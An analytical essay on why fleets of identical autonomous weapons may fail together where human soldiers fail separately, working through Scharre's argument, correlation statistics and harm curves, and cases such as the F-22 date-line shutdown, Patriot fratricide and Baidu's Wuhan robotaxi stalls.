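# Correlated failure in identical military machines and in human subordinates

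## The difference between copied machines and human subordinates

Soldiers sent into an area have had much the same training and carry the same orders, but each looks and judges separately, so on a bad day some will shoot at the wrong thing while most will not. When a thousand drones all run the same trained model, they share its flaws. If the model mistakes a certain friendly vehicle for an enemy one at dusk, any drone that meets such a vehicle at dusk is likely to make the same mistake. How much force a commander can safely delegate therefore depends on both how often subordinates err and whether they err together.

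Armies have always relied on delegation, which means handing over a task along with the choices it involves. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes autonomy as delegating to a machine a task that a person used to do. In an autonomous weapon, that task is choosing and attacking targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers any weapon that does both without further human action once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself, but a person still picks or approves each target.

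In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test from around mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) treats the test as fact and reports that such machines also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is more sceptical and holds that nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, though Russia's V2U comes close. A thousand drones under one model is therefore still a projection. But copying the software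 from ten drones to a thousand is comparatively easy, and Mako warns that updates could spread across units faster than American doctrine can adapt.

### Failing separately and failing together

Scharre uses "failure" to mean any loss of effective control, in which the machine stops doing what its operator intended, even if nothing breaks. For example, a targeting program has failed if it runs without errors but selects an ambulance as a target.

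Failures are independent when one unit's failure does not change the probability that another has failed. They are correlated when several units fail together more often than independence would predict. If one soldier's rifle jams, the next soldier's rifle is little more likely to jam, unless both drew ammunition from the same bad batch. The bad batch is a common cause, meaning one fault, input, signal or order that makes several units fail.

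A fault can go unnoticed until some situation, the trigger, causes a failure. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The crossing triggered a fault that was already in the code. Everyone knew the date line existed, but testing had not shown how the software would react to it.

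A single outside event can also disable separate pieces of equipment. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami topped the flood walls and knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators. Identical copies can also fail together from an internal cause, because they all have the same hidden faults wherever they are used.

### Scharre's argument

Scharre compares two versions of the same weapon rather than robots and infantry. One version waits for a person to approve each target and the other does not, and he asks what happens when the targeting goes wrong.

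He starts from the premise that some faults will survive testing. By the figures he cites, the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and very rigorous testing has reduced that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lowest rate it would contain about 2,000 errors. Most will be harmless, but nobody can check every combination of circumstances to find out which errors are not.

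A flaw that causes one weapon to fail, or lets an enemy hack it, is probably present in every identical weapon. Humans, by contrast, "tend to be idiosyncratic," he writes, and several people in the same situation may come to quite different conclusions. One person's mistake can kill many, but thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake.

From this Scharre concludes that a weapon could fail less often than a human-controlled one and still be the more dangerous of the two. A fleet that fails all at once could kill large numbers of civilians, escalate a crisis that nobody meant to escalate, or commit mass fratricide, with weapons across the front turning on their own side. This is a claim about the worst day, and a good average does not answer it. (The arithmetic behind it comes in the next section.)

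Concern about identical weapons failing together arose with older automated systems and has carried over to AI. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Branko Ruzic discusses an American Patriot air-defence battery that shot down a British Tornado over Iraq in 2003. Ruzic attributes this to a single battery's identification system, and says a failure today would be "replicated across every node running the same AI model." This contrast is too sharp, because the older system had shared faults too. Scharre notes that a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 the day after the Tornado was shot down, and that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. In 2026 ARI applied Scharre's wider argument to weapons built on machine learning. Engineers could in principle trace why an older rule-based system acted as it did, but a trained model can go wrong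 in unfamiliar conditions while still reporting high confidence, and neither the operator nor the model can reliably flag the error in time. ARI focuses on the single weapon and says little about copies, but a fleet of copies will also keep repeating a fault for longer if the fault gives no warning.

### Aggregate damage potential

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between the time it starts to fail and the time someone corrects it or it stops. This depends on its armament, the kind of target it attacks, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, its range, and how long correction takes. Aggregate damage potential is the total for all weapons of that type in operation at one time.

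He shows what these parts do by imagining the same radar-seeking sensor, with the same targeting fault, in three weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen. If the sensor confuses friend and foe, the missile will probably hit one wrong target, and the pilot can decline to fire again. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It can also destroy only one target, but it has far more time to find a wrong one, and the operator may be unable to recall any already in the air. A fully autonomous drone with the same sensor could stay up for 8 to 24 hours, roam thousands of miles and keep firing until its missiles ran out.

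Scharre gives no formula, but a rough ceiling is easy to write down. Suppose *N* weapons each carry *m* missiles and can fire *r* of them an hour, and *T* hours pass before someone halts the fleet. The number of wrong shots cannot exceed

*N* × min(*m*, *r* × *T*),

that is, the number of weapons times whichever is smaller, what each one carries or what each one has time to fire. Take a thousand drones with four missiles apiece, firing at most two an hour. A halt after thirty minutes caps the damage at 1,000 shots. After two hours the cap is 4,000, and a later halt saves nothing because the missiles are gone. Armament then sets the harm per shot, and reach sets who is within range.

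This is an upper limit on the damage, not a forecast. A thousand soldiers could also do great damage if they fired all their ammunition at their own side, but nobody expects them to. Scharre argues that copied machines could come much closer to their limit than soldiers would to theirs.

### Three claims inside the argument

That case bundles together three claims, and they could turn out to be true to different degrees.

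One claim is that machine copies fail together. The F-22 episode supports this about as directly as a single case can, but it was a favourable case because all eight aircraft were on the same deployment and crossing the International Date Line. Copies with the same fault do not always meet its trigger at the same time. If a thousand drones are spread along a front and the trigger is a rare paint scheme in low sun, they may fail one or two at a time, and someone may notice the pattern in time. If the trigger is a date, a software update or a false signal that reaches every unit, they may all fail within minutes.

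Scharre also asserts that soldiers fail separately because people differ, but offers no measurements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software testing, notes that people taught from the same curriculum and textbooks also make correlated mistakes, which is a reason to doubt Scharre's claim. It treats a human reviewer's independence from a machine as something to measure, and warns that a badly organised review easily destroys that independence.

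The remaining claim is that soldiers correct one another. Scharre makes a related point when he writes that people can ignore orders that make no sense. Troops who hear a radio order to attack friendly forces may suspect an enemy trick, and troops who receive their own base's coordinates as a target may assume there has been an error. But refusing a bad order is not quite the same as stopping a comrade. To do that, a soldier has to see the mistake, have time to act, and be willing to speak up or disobey. Soldiers who err independently may still be unable to correct each other, for example because they are in different valleys.

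Scharre's preferred remedy, a semi-autonomous fleet whose operators approve the shots, depends on both of the claims about people. Such a fleet also runs copied software, so its only variety is among the operators. If they approve whatever the screen shows, that variety protects nobody. The Patriot shot at a Tornado in 2003 required the operator's approval, and the operator gave it, relying on the machine's wrong identification.

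### Degrees of sameness

Machines can be identical to different degrees. In the strictest case, two drones run the same model weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. These drones should give the same answer when given the same image. In the field, no two drones see exactly the same image, and this difference alone causes some variation in their answers.

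Drones with the same software but different sensors can differ more in how they fail. Glare that blinds a daylight camera may not affect a thermal one, while a bad rule about what counts as hostile will affect both. Different products from one supplier may still share code libraries, test procedures and an update channel. Rival companies may have trained their models on the same data, with the same gaps. ARI gives the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery. Maven's vision system had trained on pictures from the Middle East and was of little use over Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of that country. Any other model trained only on the first set of pictures would probably have done poorly there too, whichever company had built it.

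Even models with nothing in common internally can fail together if they rely on the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of different AI models that vote before acting. Soldiers are not fully independent of one another either, because they share schools, doctrine and intelligence reports, although each has a different brain.

### Two objections

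In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller says he thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning. Heller instead describes a terrified new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, has recently watched a friend die and now comes upon boys with realistic toy guns. He reports that psychologists believe people make almost 95 percent of their decisions by quick rules of thumb, and the share is probably higher in combat.

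Heller is answering critics who say that machines cannot obey the laws of war. Much of his answer does not affect Scharre's argument, because Scharre already grants that the machine may err less often. But Heller also describes human errors as systematic, meaning that they push judgement in a predictable direction, and stereotypes are among the causes. If fear and a shared stereotype push a whole company of soldiers the same way, their mistakes are not independent. Heller does not draw that conclusion, but it is a bigger problem for Scharre than anything about average accuracy. Another of Heller's points helps Scharre. Heller insists that autonomous weapons do not really decide anything, but carry out targeting rules that people gave them beforehand. If so, a thousand drones all act on one set of human choices, made once.

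Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, finds low real risk in the usual fears about military AI: that it will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The finding does not cover a fault shared across a fleet. Lewis does give a reason for concern, which is that many operational problems begin as breakdowns in communication. People usually sort these out by continuing to talk, but weapons working out of contact may not allow time for that.

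The more serious challenge in Lewis's report is that no soldier or weapon is truly autonomous. Rules of engagement, planning, testing and the commander's stated intent shape every use of force, and they can restrain a drone as well as a rifleman. Lewis's main example is the international force in Afghanistan under General Stanley McChrystal, which changed its guidance, planning and training and killed fewer civilians over time. This is good evidence that an institution can correct a whole army. It also means that instructions from the top changed the behaviour of thousands of supposedly idiosyncratic people in the same direction, and bad instructions can do the same.

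## How correlation changes the size and likelihood of harm

Basic probability theory is enough to check Scharre's claim that copied weapons could fail less often than human-controlled ones and still be more dangerous. The calculation requires the probability that one unit fails, the correlation between failures, and a judgement about how harm grows as more units fail. That judgement usually determines the answer, and for one kind of harm the copies are safer.

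### The average and the spread

Suppose a commander sends out *N* units on one occasion, such as a night's patrol, and each has probability *p* of failing. Let *X*ᵢ equal 1 if unit *i* fails and 0 otherwise, and let *K* be the number of failures, the sum of the *X*ᵢ. Each *X*ᵢ has expected value *p*, and expected values add whether or not the variables are correlated, so the expected number of failures is *Np*. A thousand drones with *p* = 0.001 average one failure a night, however strongly their failures are correlated.

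The variance, which measures how far *K* tends to stray from its average, does depend on correlation. A single *X*ᵢ has variance *p*(1−*p*). The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of units, and there are *N*(*N*−1) such pairs. By definition the failure correlation ρ is a pair's covariance divided by *p*(1−*p*), so each pair contributes ρ*p*(1−*p*). Adding everything up gives

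Var(*K*) = *Np*(1−*p*) × (1 + (*N*−1)ρ).

If some pairs are more strongly correlated than others, the formula still holds with the average ρ.

When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that, if one unit fails, another given unit fails on the same night. The exact chance is *p* + ρ(1−*p*). With *p* = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, it is about 10%, a hundred times the ordinary risk.

The thousand drones average one failure a night at any level of correlation, but correlation changes how widely the number varies. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure on a given night is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If they are perfect copies that always meet the same situation (ρ = 1), there is a 99.9% chance that none fails and a 0.1% chance that all thousand do. The variance is about 1 for independent drones, 101 at ρ = 0.1, and 999 for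 perfect copies, giving standard deviations of about 1, 10, and 32.

The ρ of 0.1 assumed here is plausible. Reliability engineers describe shared failure with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures caused by events that also disable its partners. For a single pair of units that rarely fail, the beta factor nearly equals ρ. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives 1 to 10% as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values where components share an environment, a design or maintenance. Identical drones on one front could easily share all three.

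### The effective number of units

Dividing *K* by *N* gives the fraction of the force that fails, whose variance is *p*(1−*p*)(1 + (*N*−1)ρ)/*N*. A force of *M* independent units would have variance *p*(1−*p*)/*M*. The two match when

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N*−1)ρ).

This *M* is the effective number of independent units. For a thousand drones at ρ = 0.1 it is 9.9, so the failing fraction varies as much as it would in a force of about ten independent drones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) takes the formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, where ten people from one neighbourhood give a pollster less information than ten people from all over the country.

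The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges. At ρ = 0.1, going from a thousand drones to a million raises it only from 9.9 to 10. The million drones would average a thousand failures a night. If failures were independent, the typical deviation from that average would be about 32, so a commander could plan for roughly a thousand failures. At ρ = 0.1, the deviation would be about 10,000, and the average would be nearly useless for planning. Even a very weak correlation affects a large force. At ρ = 0.001, the effective number for a thousand drones is only 500.

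This ceiling assumes that ρ stays the same as the force grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna show that if ρ falls with size, the effective number can keep rising. Adding more copies over the same valley would not lower the average ρ, but sending additional drones to new regions, where the weather and vehicles differ, or splitting the fleet among several designs might lower it somewhat.

Treating the thousand drones as ten independent ones gives the right spread but is a poor guide to the chance of any particular disaster. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, uses a simple model of correlation in which all units act as one with probability ρ and independently otherwise. At ρ = 0.1, the thousand drones act independently on nine nights out of ten, and the chance of at least one failure on a given night is 57%, compared with 1% for ten independent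 drones. The thousand would also all fail together about one night in ten thousand, whereas ten independent drones would all fail with probability 10⁻³⁰.

### Three harm curves

Whether a larger spread is bad depends on how harm grows with *K*. The table compares a thousand independent units with a thousand perfect copies, both at *p* = 0.001. The last column is the break-even failure rate, at which the copies would do the same expected harm as the independent units.

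| How harm grows | Expected harm, independent units | Expected harm, perfect copies | Break-even failure rate for copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *K* | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| With the square of *K* | 2 | 1,000 | 0.000002 |
| One failure is the whole catastrophe | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.63 |

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, correlation does not affect expected harm, which is a constant times *Np*. For a commander who cares only about expected harm, the better force is therefore the one that errs less often, and Scharre's argument does not apply.

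If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, *K*, ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one. The expected value of *K*² is the variance plus the square of the mean, which comes to 2 for the independent units and 1,000 for the copies. For the copies to cause no more expected harm than the independent units, their failure rate would have to be about 500 times lower, or one fleet-wide failure in 500,000 nights. In general, the rate would have to be lower by a factor of *N*/(1 − *p* + *Np*), which is close to *N* when the expected number of failures is far below one a night.

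That factor of 500 depends on the shape of the curve. Using the cube of *K* instead of the square would raise it to about 200,000. The factor also depends on the soldiers being independent of one another. If they had a ρ of 0.01, their expected squared harm would rise from 2 to 12, and the copies would need to be only about 80 times more reliable. At a ρ of 0.1 among soldiers, the factor falls to 10. A correlation too weak to notice in daily life would take away most of the soldiers' advantage, so arguing for human variety requires measuring how independent soldiers are, not just observing that they differ.

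In the table's last row, a single failure does all the damage and further failures add nothing. Independent units have a 63% chance of causing the catastrophe on a given night, compared with 0.1% for copies. The copies could fail more than 600 times as often and still be no worse. Correlation is an advantage here because it confines the failures to one night in 1,000 on average.

These results follow from a general rule. Among all forces with the same *N* and *p*, perfect copies do the most expected harm if each further failure adds more harm than the last, and the least if each further failure adds less.

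A risk that looks remote for one patrol may also be likely over a long war. If each night's risk is independent of the others, the perfect copies have a 63% chance of at least one total failure in a thousand nights. Independent units have only about a one in ten thousand chance of ever losing ten in a single night over the same period. Engineers can lower the risk if a small failure exposes the fault early, but perfect copies always fail together, so no small failure can reveal the fault first.

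### Which military harms fit which curve

Civilian deaths from scattered wrong strikes are probably the harm that comes closest to being proportional to the number of failures. If each wrong strike kills one family, ten strikes kill ten families, whether they happen on one night or over ten years. Deaths rise faster than the number of strikes when the strikes come so close together that hospitals and rescuers cannot cope, because people die who would have lived if the strikes had been further apart.

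Large-scale fratricide better fits the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. An army can replace one vehicle destroyed by its own drones, but losing hundreds along one front within an hour may open a gap that the enemy can advance through, and the harm is then far greater than the sum of the vehicles lost. Simultaneous loss of air defences or supply convoys would have much the same effect, because reserves can cover only a few gaps at once.

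But these curves must flatten eventually, since an army can lose a front only once. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures up to a hundred, then stops growing. The copies' expected harm falls from 1,000 to 10, against 2 for the independent units, and the break-even factor falls from 500 to 5. Copies are still worse at an equal failure rate, but copies of a model ten times more reliable than a soldier would now cause less expected harm than independent soldiers.

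Some harms grow little after the first few machines fail. Scharre reports that the UN researcher John Borrie compared an autonomous weapon that no longer responds to commands to a mad guard dog, and said it can disrupt operations without firing a shot, much as an accidental minefield would. One such drone may close a valley to friendly troops, but a second over the same valley adds little further harm.

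The curve is hardest to draw for accidental war. Scharre considers armed autonomous drones patrolling a disputed area during a crisis. The Harpy cannot return, so launching one is a decision to use force, but a recoverable drone can patrol before any fighting starts. Sending one out fully autonomous could therefore leave the decision to start hostilities to the drone. If any unauthorised strike would start the war, the bottom row of the table applies, and a thousand independent border guards are more dangerous than a thousand copied drones with the same failure rate. Scharre lists both escalation and mass fratricide as dangers of a fleet-wide failure, but correlation may make escalation less likely and mass fratricide more likely.

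Governments do not always go to war over one stray shot, though. Suppose each wrong strike independently has a 1% chance of starting a war. The nightly risk of war is then about 1% with independent units and 0.1% with copies, so the copies are still safer. Now suppose the other side accepts an apology for up to nine strikes but treats ten or more as a deliberate attack. The risk is then one in ten million with independent units and still 0.1% with copies, or roughly ten thousand times higher with copies. The second assumption seems more realistic between states with a working hotline, since one strike can pass for an accident while a thousand along a border look like an offensive, but it may not be more realistic between nuclear powers on high alert.

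### Uncertainty about the failure rate

The analysis so far treats *p* as known, but in practice nobody knows a new design's true failure rate, and this uncertainty also makes failures correlated. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the vision model shared by a group of drones has no serious fault, in which case it never fails. If it does have a fault, each drone has an independent 10% chance of failing on the night. The average failure rate is still 0.001, but ρ is now about 0.1. No signal passes between the drones, but their failures are correlated because either all of them have the fault or none does. Once one drone fails, the engineers know the fault exists, and their estimate of the risk for every other drone rises from 0.1% to 10%.

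More generally, call the true failure rate θ and let *p* be its average over everything it might turn out to be. If the units fail independently at any given θ, the covariance of a pair equals the variance of θ, so

ρ = Var(θ) / (*p*(1−*p*)).

The beta-binomial model replaces the two possible rates in the example with a smooth range that follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average rate is α/(α+β), and ρ is 1/(α+β+1). For the thousand drones at ρ = 0.1, α is 0.009 and β is 8.991. Nearly all the probability lies on rates very close to zero, with a thin tail reaching 10%, 20% and beyond.

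Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, compare several models with the same *p* and ρ and find their distributions "drastically different". The distributions for the thousand drones also differ widely across the three middle rows below, although all three have a ρ of about 0.1.

| Model, with *p* = 0.001 | At least 1 failure | At least 10 | At least 500 |
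|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | 63% | 1 in 10 million | practically never |
| 1% chance of a hidden fault | 1% | 1% | practically never |
| Beta-binomial | 4% | 1.8% | about 1 in 270,000 |
| All act as one on one night in ten | 57% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Perfect copies | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Expected squared harm depends only on the mean and the variance, so it is about 100 in each of the middle rows. But the risk of a catastrophe that needs just one failure ranges from 1% to 57% across those rows. Partial correlation can also do more harm than perfect correlation. If harm stops growing at a hundred failures, as in the example of the front, the hidden fault does about nine times as much expected harm as perfect copies. Losing about a hundred drones is then about as harmful as losing all of them, and it happens one night in a hundred rather than one in a thousand.

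Lagos and Ávila found the same problem in ordinary engineering when they applied six failure models to systems of 30 components. They set every model to the same pairwise beta factor, which measures how often pairs of components fail together. Across the models, the average number of components lost in the first failure event ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 with a beta factor of 5%, and from 1.94 to 15 with a beta factor of 50%. The pairwise beta factor is therefore not enough to predict how large the worst events will be.

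Whether failures are correlated always depends on what one holds fixed. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, prove that any pattern of joint failures, however strongly correlated, can also be written as independent failures given some hidden quantities. Two papers on AI agents seem to disagree for this reason. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent samples from one model have ρ = 0 by construction, while *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) treats such samples as positively correlated, because some questions are harder than others. The samples are independent on one fixed question, but over a mixed set of questions they succeed and fail together. A commander deciding whether to launch can hold fixed only what is known at that moment, so for that decision the engineers' ignorance of a fault counts as correlation between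 the drones.

Nuclear engineers call this effect state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose a type of pump fails on demand with a probability of either 0 or 2%, and both are equally likely. One pump fails 1% of the time on average, so multiplying gives a one in 10,000 chance that two pumps both fail. The correct figure is two in 10,000, the average of 0 and 4 in 10,000. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, warns that neglecting the effect understates both the average risk and the uncertainty around it. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, wants operators to include the effect in a plant's risk figures unless they can justify omitting it as negligible. Choi adds that it often makes little difference to a reactor's total risk, partly because many different kinds of fault contribute to that total. A fleet running one model has much less variety in its faults.

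### Why average test scores mislead

Testing can greatly reduce this uncertainty if θ is a single fixed number. In the beta-binomial example, a thousand clean test runs would cut the expected failure rate from 0.001 to about 0.000009, and ρ from 0.1 to 0.001. But a vision model's failure rate probably changes with the light, the terrain and the enemy's camouflage, so θ differs from night to night. Testing across many conditions then gives a precise estimate of the average θ but does not reduce the variation between nights.

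Suppose a developer runs a million simulated engagements and counts a thousand failures. The average failure rate of 0.001 is hardly in doubt, but two very different models could produce it. One fails at random, with a one-in-a-thousand chance in every setting. The other fails only when low sun falls on wet snow, a setting that makes up a thousandth of the test set, and it fails there every time. If a thousand drones all meet low sun on wet snow one evening, the first model produces about one failure and the second produces a thousand. The developer can tell the two models apart only by breaking down the results by setting.

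Repeating a test in the same setting adds little evidence, so a count of test runs can greatly overstate how much evidence there is. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven AI language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the benchmark's balanced half, the ten judgements had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so together they gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements. A statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. These were small text models judging the same item repeatedly, so the figures do not apply to drones that see different scenes.

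Field records have a similar gap. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have plenty of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about the share of failures that affect several components together. Every hour that any unit runs helps them estimate the total rate, but they learn much about the share only from joint failures, which are rare.

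The developer would need 1.5 million trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that copies meet the break-even rate for squared harm, which is one fleet-wide failure in 500,000 nights. This figure comes from a standard rule of thumb that *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The conditions would have to be drawn afresh for each trial, in the same mix that war would bring. Simulators could run that many trials, but nobody can be sure that the mix would be right. The F-22's testers could have flown any number of sorties on one side of the date line without learning what would happen when the aircraft crossed it.

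## How one fault reaches a whole fleet

After the computers on several F-22s failed at the date line in 2007, the Air Force began fixing roughly 87 of the jets, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007). At most twelve had been on their way to Japan. The rest presumably had the same fault, but nothing had triggered it because they had never crossed the line. Identical units fail together only when they share both a fault and its trigger, so operating them in different conditions can make their failures less correlated even if they all run the same software.

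A small model shows by how much. Suppose a fleet of drones has a known fault. On a given night each drone meets the trigger with probability *q*, and a drone that meets it fails with probability *s*, independently of the others. Let κ be the correlation between two drones' encounters with the trigger, which is 1 if they always meet it together and 0 if their encounters are independent. The failure correlation is then

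ρ = κ*s*(1−*q*) / (1−*qs*),

which is close to κ*s* when the trigger is rare. If every drone that meets the trigger fails, ρ equals κ exactly.

A hypothetical fleet has a thousand drones whose vision model always fails in low sun on wet snow, and any one valley has those conditions one night in a thousand. If all the drones patrol one valley, they all fail on that night. If commanders spread them evenly over twenty valleys with independent weather, each drone shares its conditions with only 49 of the other 999. The average correlation between drones, ρ, falls to 0.049, and the effective number of independent units rises from 1 to 20. The fleet still averages one failure a night, but it now loses fifty drones on about one night in fifty instead of all thousand on one night in a thousand.

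Real valleys share weather fronts, so the gain would be smaller. Spreading the drones out does not protect against a trigger that reaches all of them at once.

The real cases fall short of the disaster Scharre fears. The jets, drone boats and robotaxis that failed in groups lost functions or stopped moving, but none fired a weapon. Patriot batteries did shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but one at a time.

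### Shared code

Reports differ on how many F-22s failed. FlightGlobal reported that 12 turned back, and *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) also reported 12 waiting in Hawaii to try again. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an Air Force account, counted 10 landing in Japan a week later. The Honolulu Advertiser's March story put six on the flight that went wrong. Scharre's figure of eight matches none of these. Perhaps the deployment had 12 aircraft and six lost their systems, but the Air Force's statements do not settle the question.

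The shutdown was also less complete than Scharre describes. In a CNN interview reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* (2007), Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, said the jets had lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. At least one pilot could still reach the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, for advice. The jets were flying together, so they all met the trigger at the same time. Rebooting did not help, and the pilots followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. The Air Force commander there called the problem "a minor issue", while Shepperd thought bad weather or combat could have made it very serious. Engineers fixed the jets within days, but neither the Air Force nor Lockheed had explained the cause when Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007) appeared that April.

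Other triggers depend on each machine's own history. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, calculated the error in 1992. Patriot counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction with no exact binary form, and lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the clock was wrong by a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the Scud nearly 700 metres from where it was.

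Any battery with the same software had the same fault, but the trigger was the time since the last restart, so two batteries would become unreliable together only if their crews had restarted them at about the same time. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, warned of the same coincidence aboard the Boeing 787 in 2015. The aircraft has four main generator control units for redundancy, but they run identical code. Each has a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power and shuts the unit down. If mechanics had switched the units on at the same time, all four would shut down together and the aircraft could lose its AC power in mid-flight. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing.

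Code also passes from one weapon to another. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on air defence for the US Army for more than 35 years, recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted them from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are much easier to mistake for one another. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

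Patriot batteries shared these rules, but their wrongful shots in 2003 happened one at a time. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, whose two crew died, found that the battery's criteria for recognising a radar-hunting missile were very broad, and the descending aircraft met them. Only an aircraft on a certain kind of path towards a battery would trigger that fault, so nothing made the other batteries fail at the same moment. The error rate was still high. Hawley counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among eleven missile engagements in that war.

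### Shared model weights and training data

Drones with the same model weights get the same scenes wrong. Engineers may be unable to find a faulty line of code, and the scenes may have no simple description. One might be a friendly truck under a tarpaulin, seen from a steep angle through haze. Each drone fails when its camera picks up such a scene. Even different models can make the same errors if their shared training data has gaps, like Project Maven's over Ukraine, or wrong labels. If the people preparing the pictures label ambulances as army trucks, any model trained on those pictures may learn to attack ambulances.

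Failures of this kind often come one by one, which gives commanders time to react. Suppose each of a thousand drones meets a rare paint scheme once in a thousand hours of flying and fires wrongly each time. The fleet then makes one mistake an hour. If commanders need six hours after the first mistake to notice it and ground the fleet, they can expect about seven wrong shots in all. But if the trigger is the first snowfall along the whole front, the fleet could make a thousand mistakes before the first report reaches headquarters.

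Six hours may be optimistic. Anyone can see that a drone has stopped, but a strike on the wrong truck looks like any other strike until someone identifies the wreck. If nothing in the model's output signals the error either, the fault can do damage for weeks without causing a large failure on any one day. The total harm then depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed, and the failure correlation on any single night may look low.

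### Shared maps and target data

A mistake at one point on a shared map affects each machine when it reaches that point. If a mapmaker shifted every coordinate by a hundred metres, all the vehicles using the map would have the wrong coordinates as soon as they loaded it. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, suspended operations in Wuhan in August 2024 over a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's later return to the city. The article gives no details of the fault.

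Wrong target data can misdirect weapons and mislead the people who check the targets. In May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that his analysts had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. The bombs worked properly and flew to the coordinates the crew had entered. Before the strike, staff had checked the target against several databases of places American forces must not bomb, but none had the embassy's new address. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. If Tenet's account is right, the checks gave little protection because they all relied on the same outdated information.

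### Shared networks and control centres

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began to stall in traffic on Wuhan's main roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters (2026) reported. A hundred days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) put the number at 80 to 100. Some passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours. Other drivers rear-ended stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

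The cause is still uncertain, and Baidu had not disclosed it by September, according to FintecDaily. Police blamed a "system failure". According to 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made them stop where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a lost connection more likely than a fault in the driving software. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes him and adds that an automated message in one car cited a "network issue".

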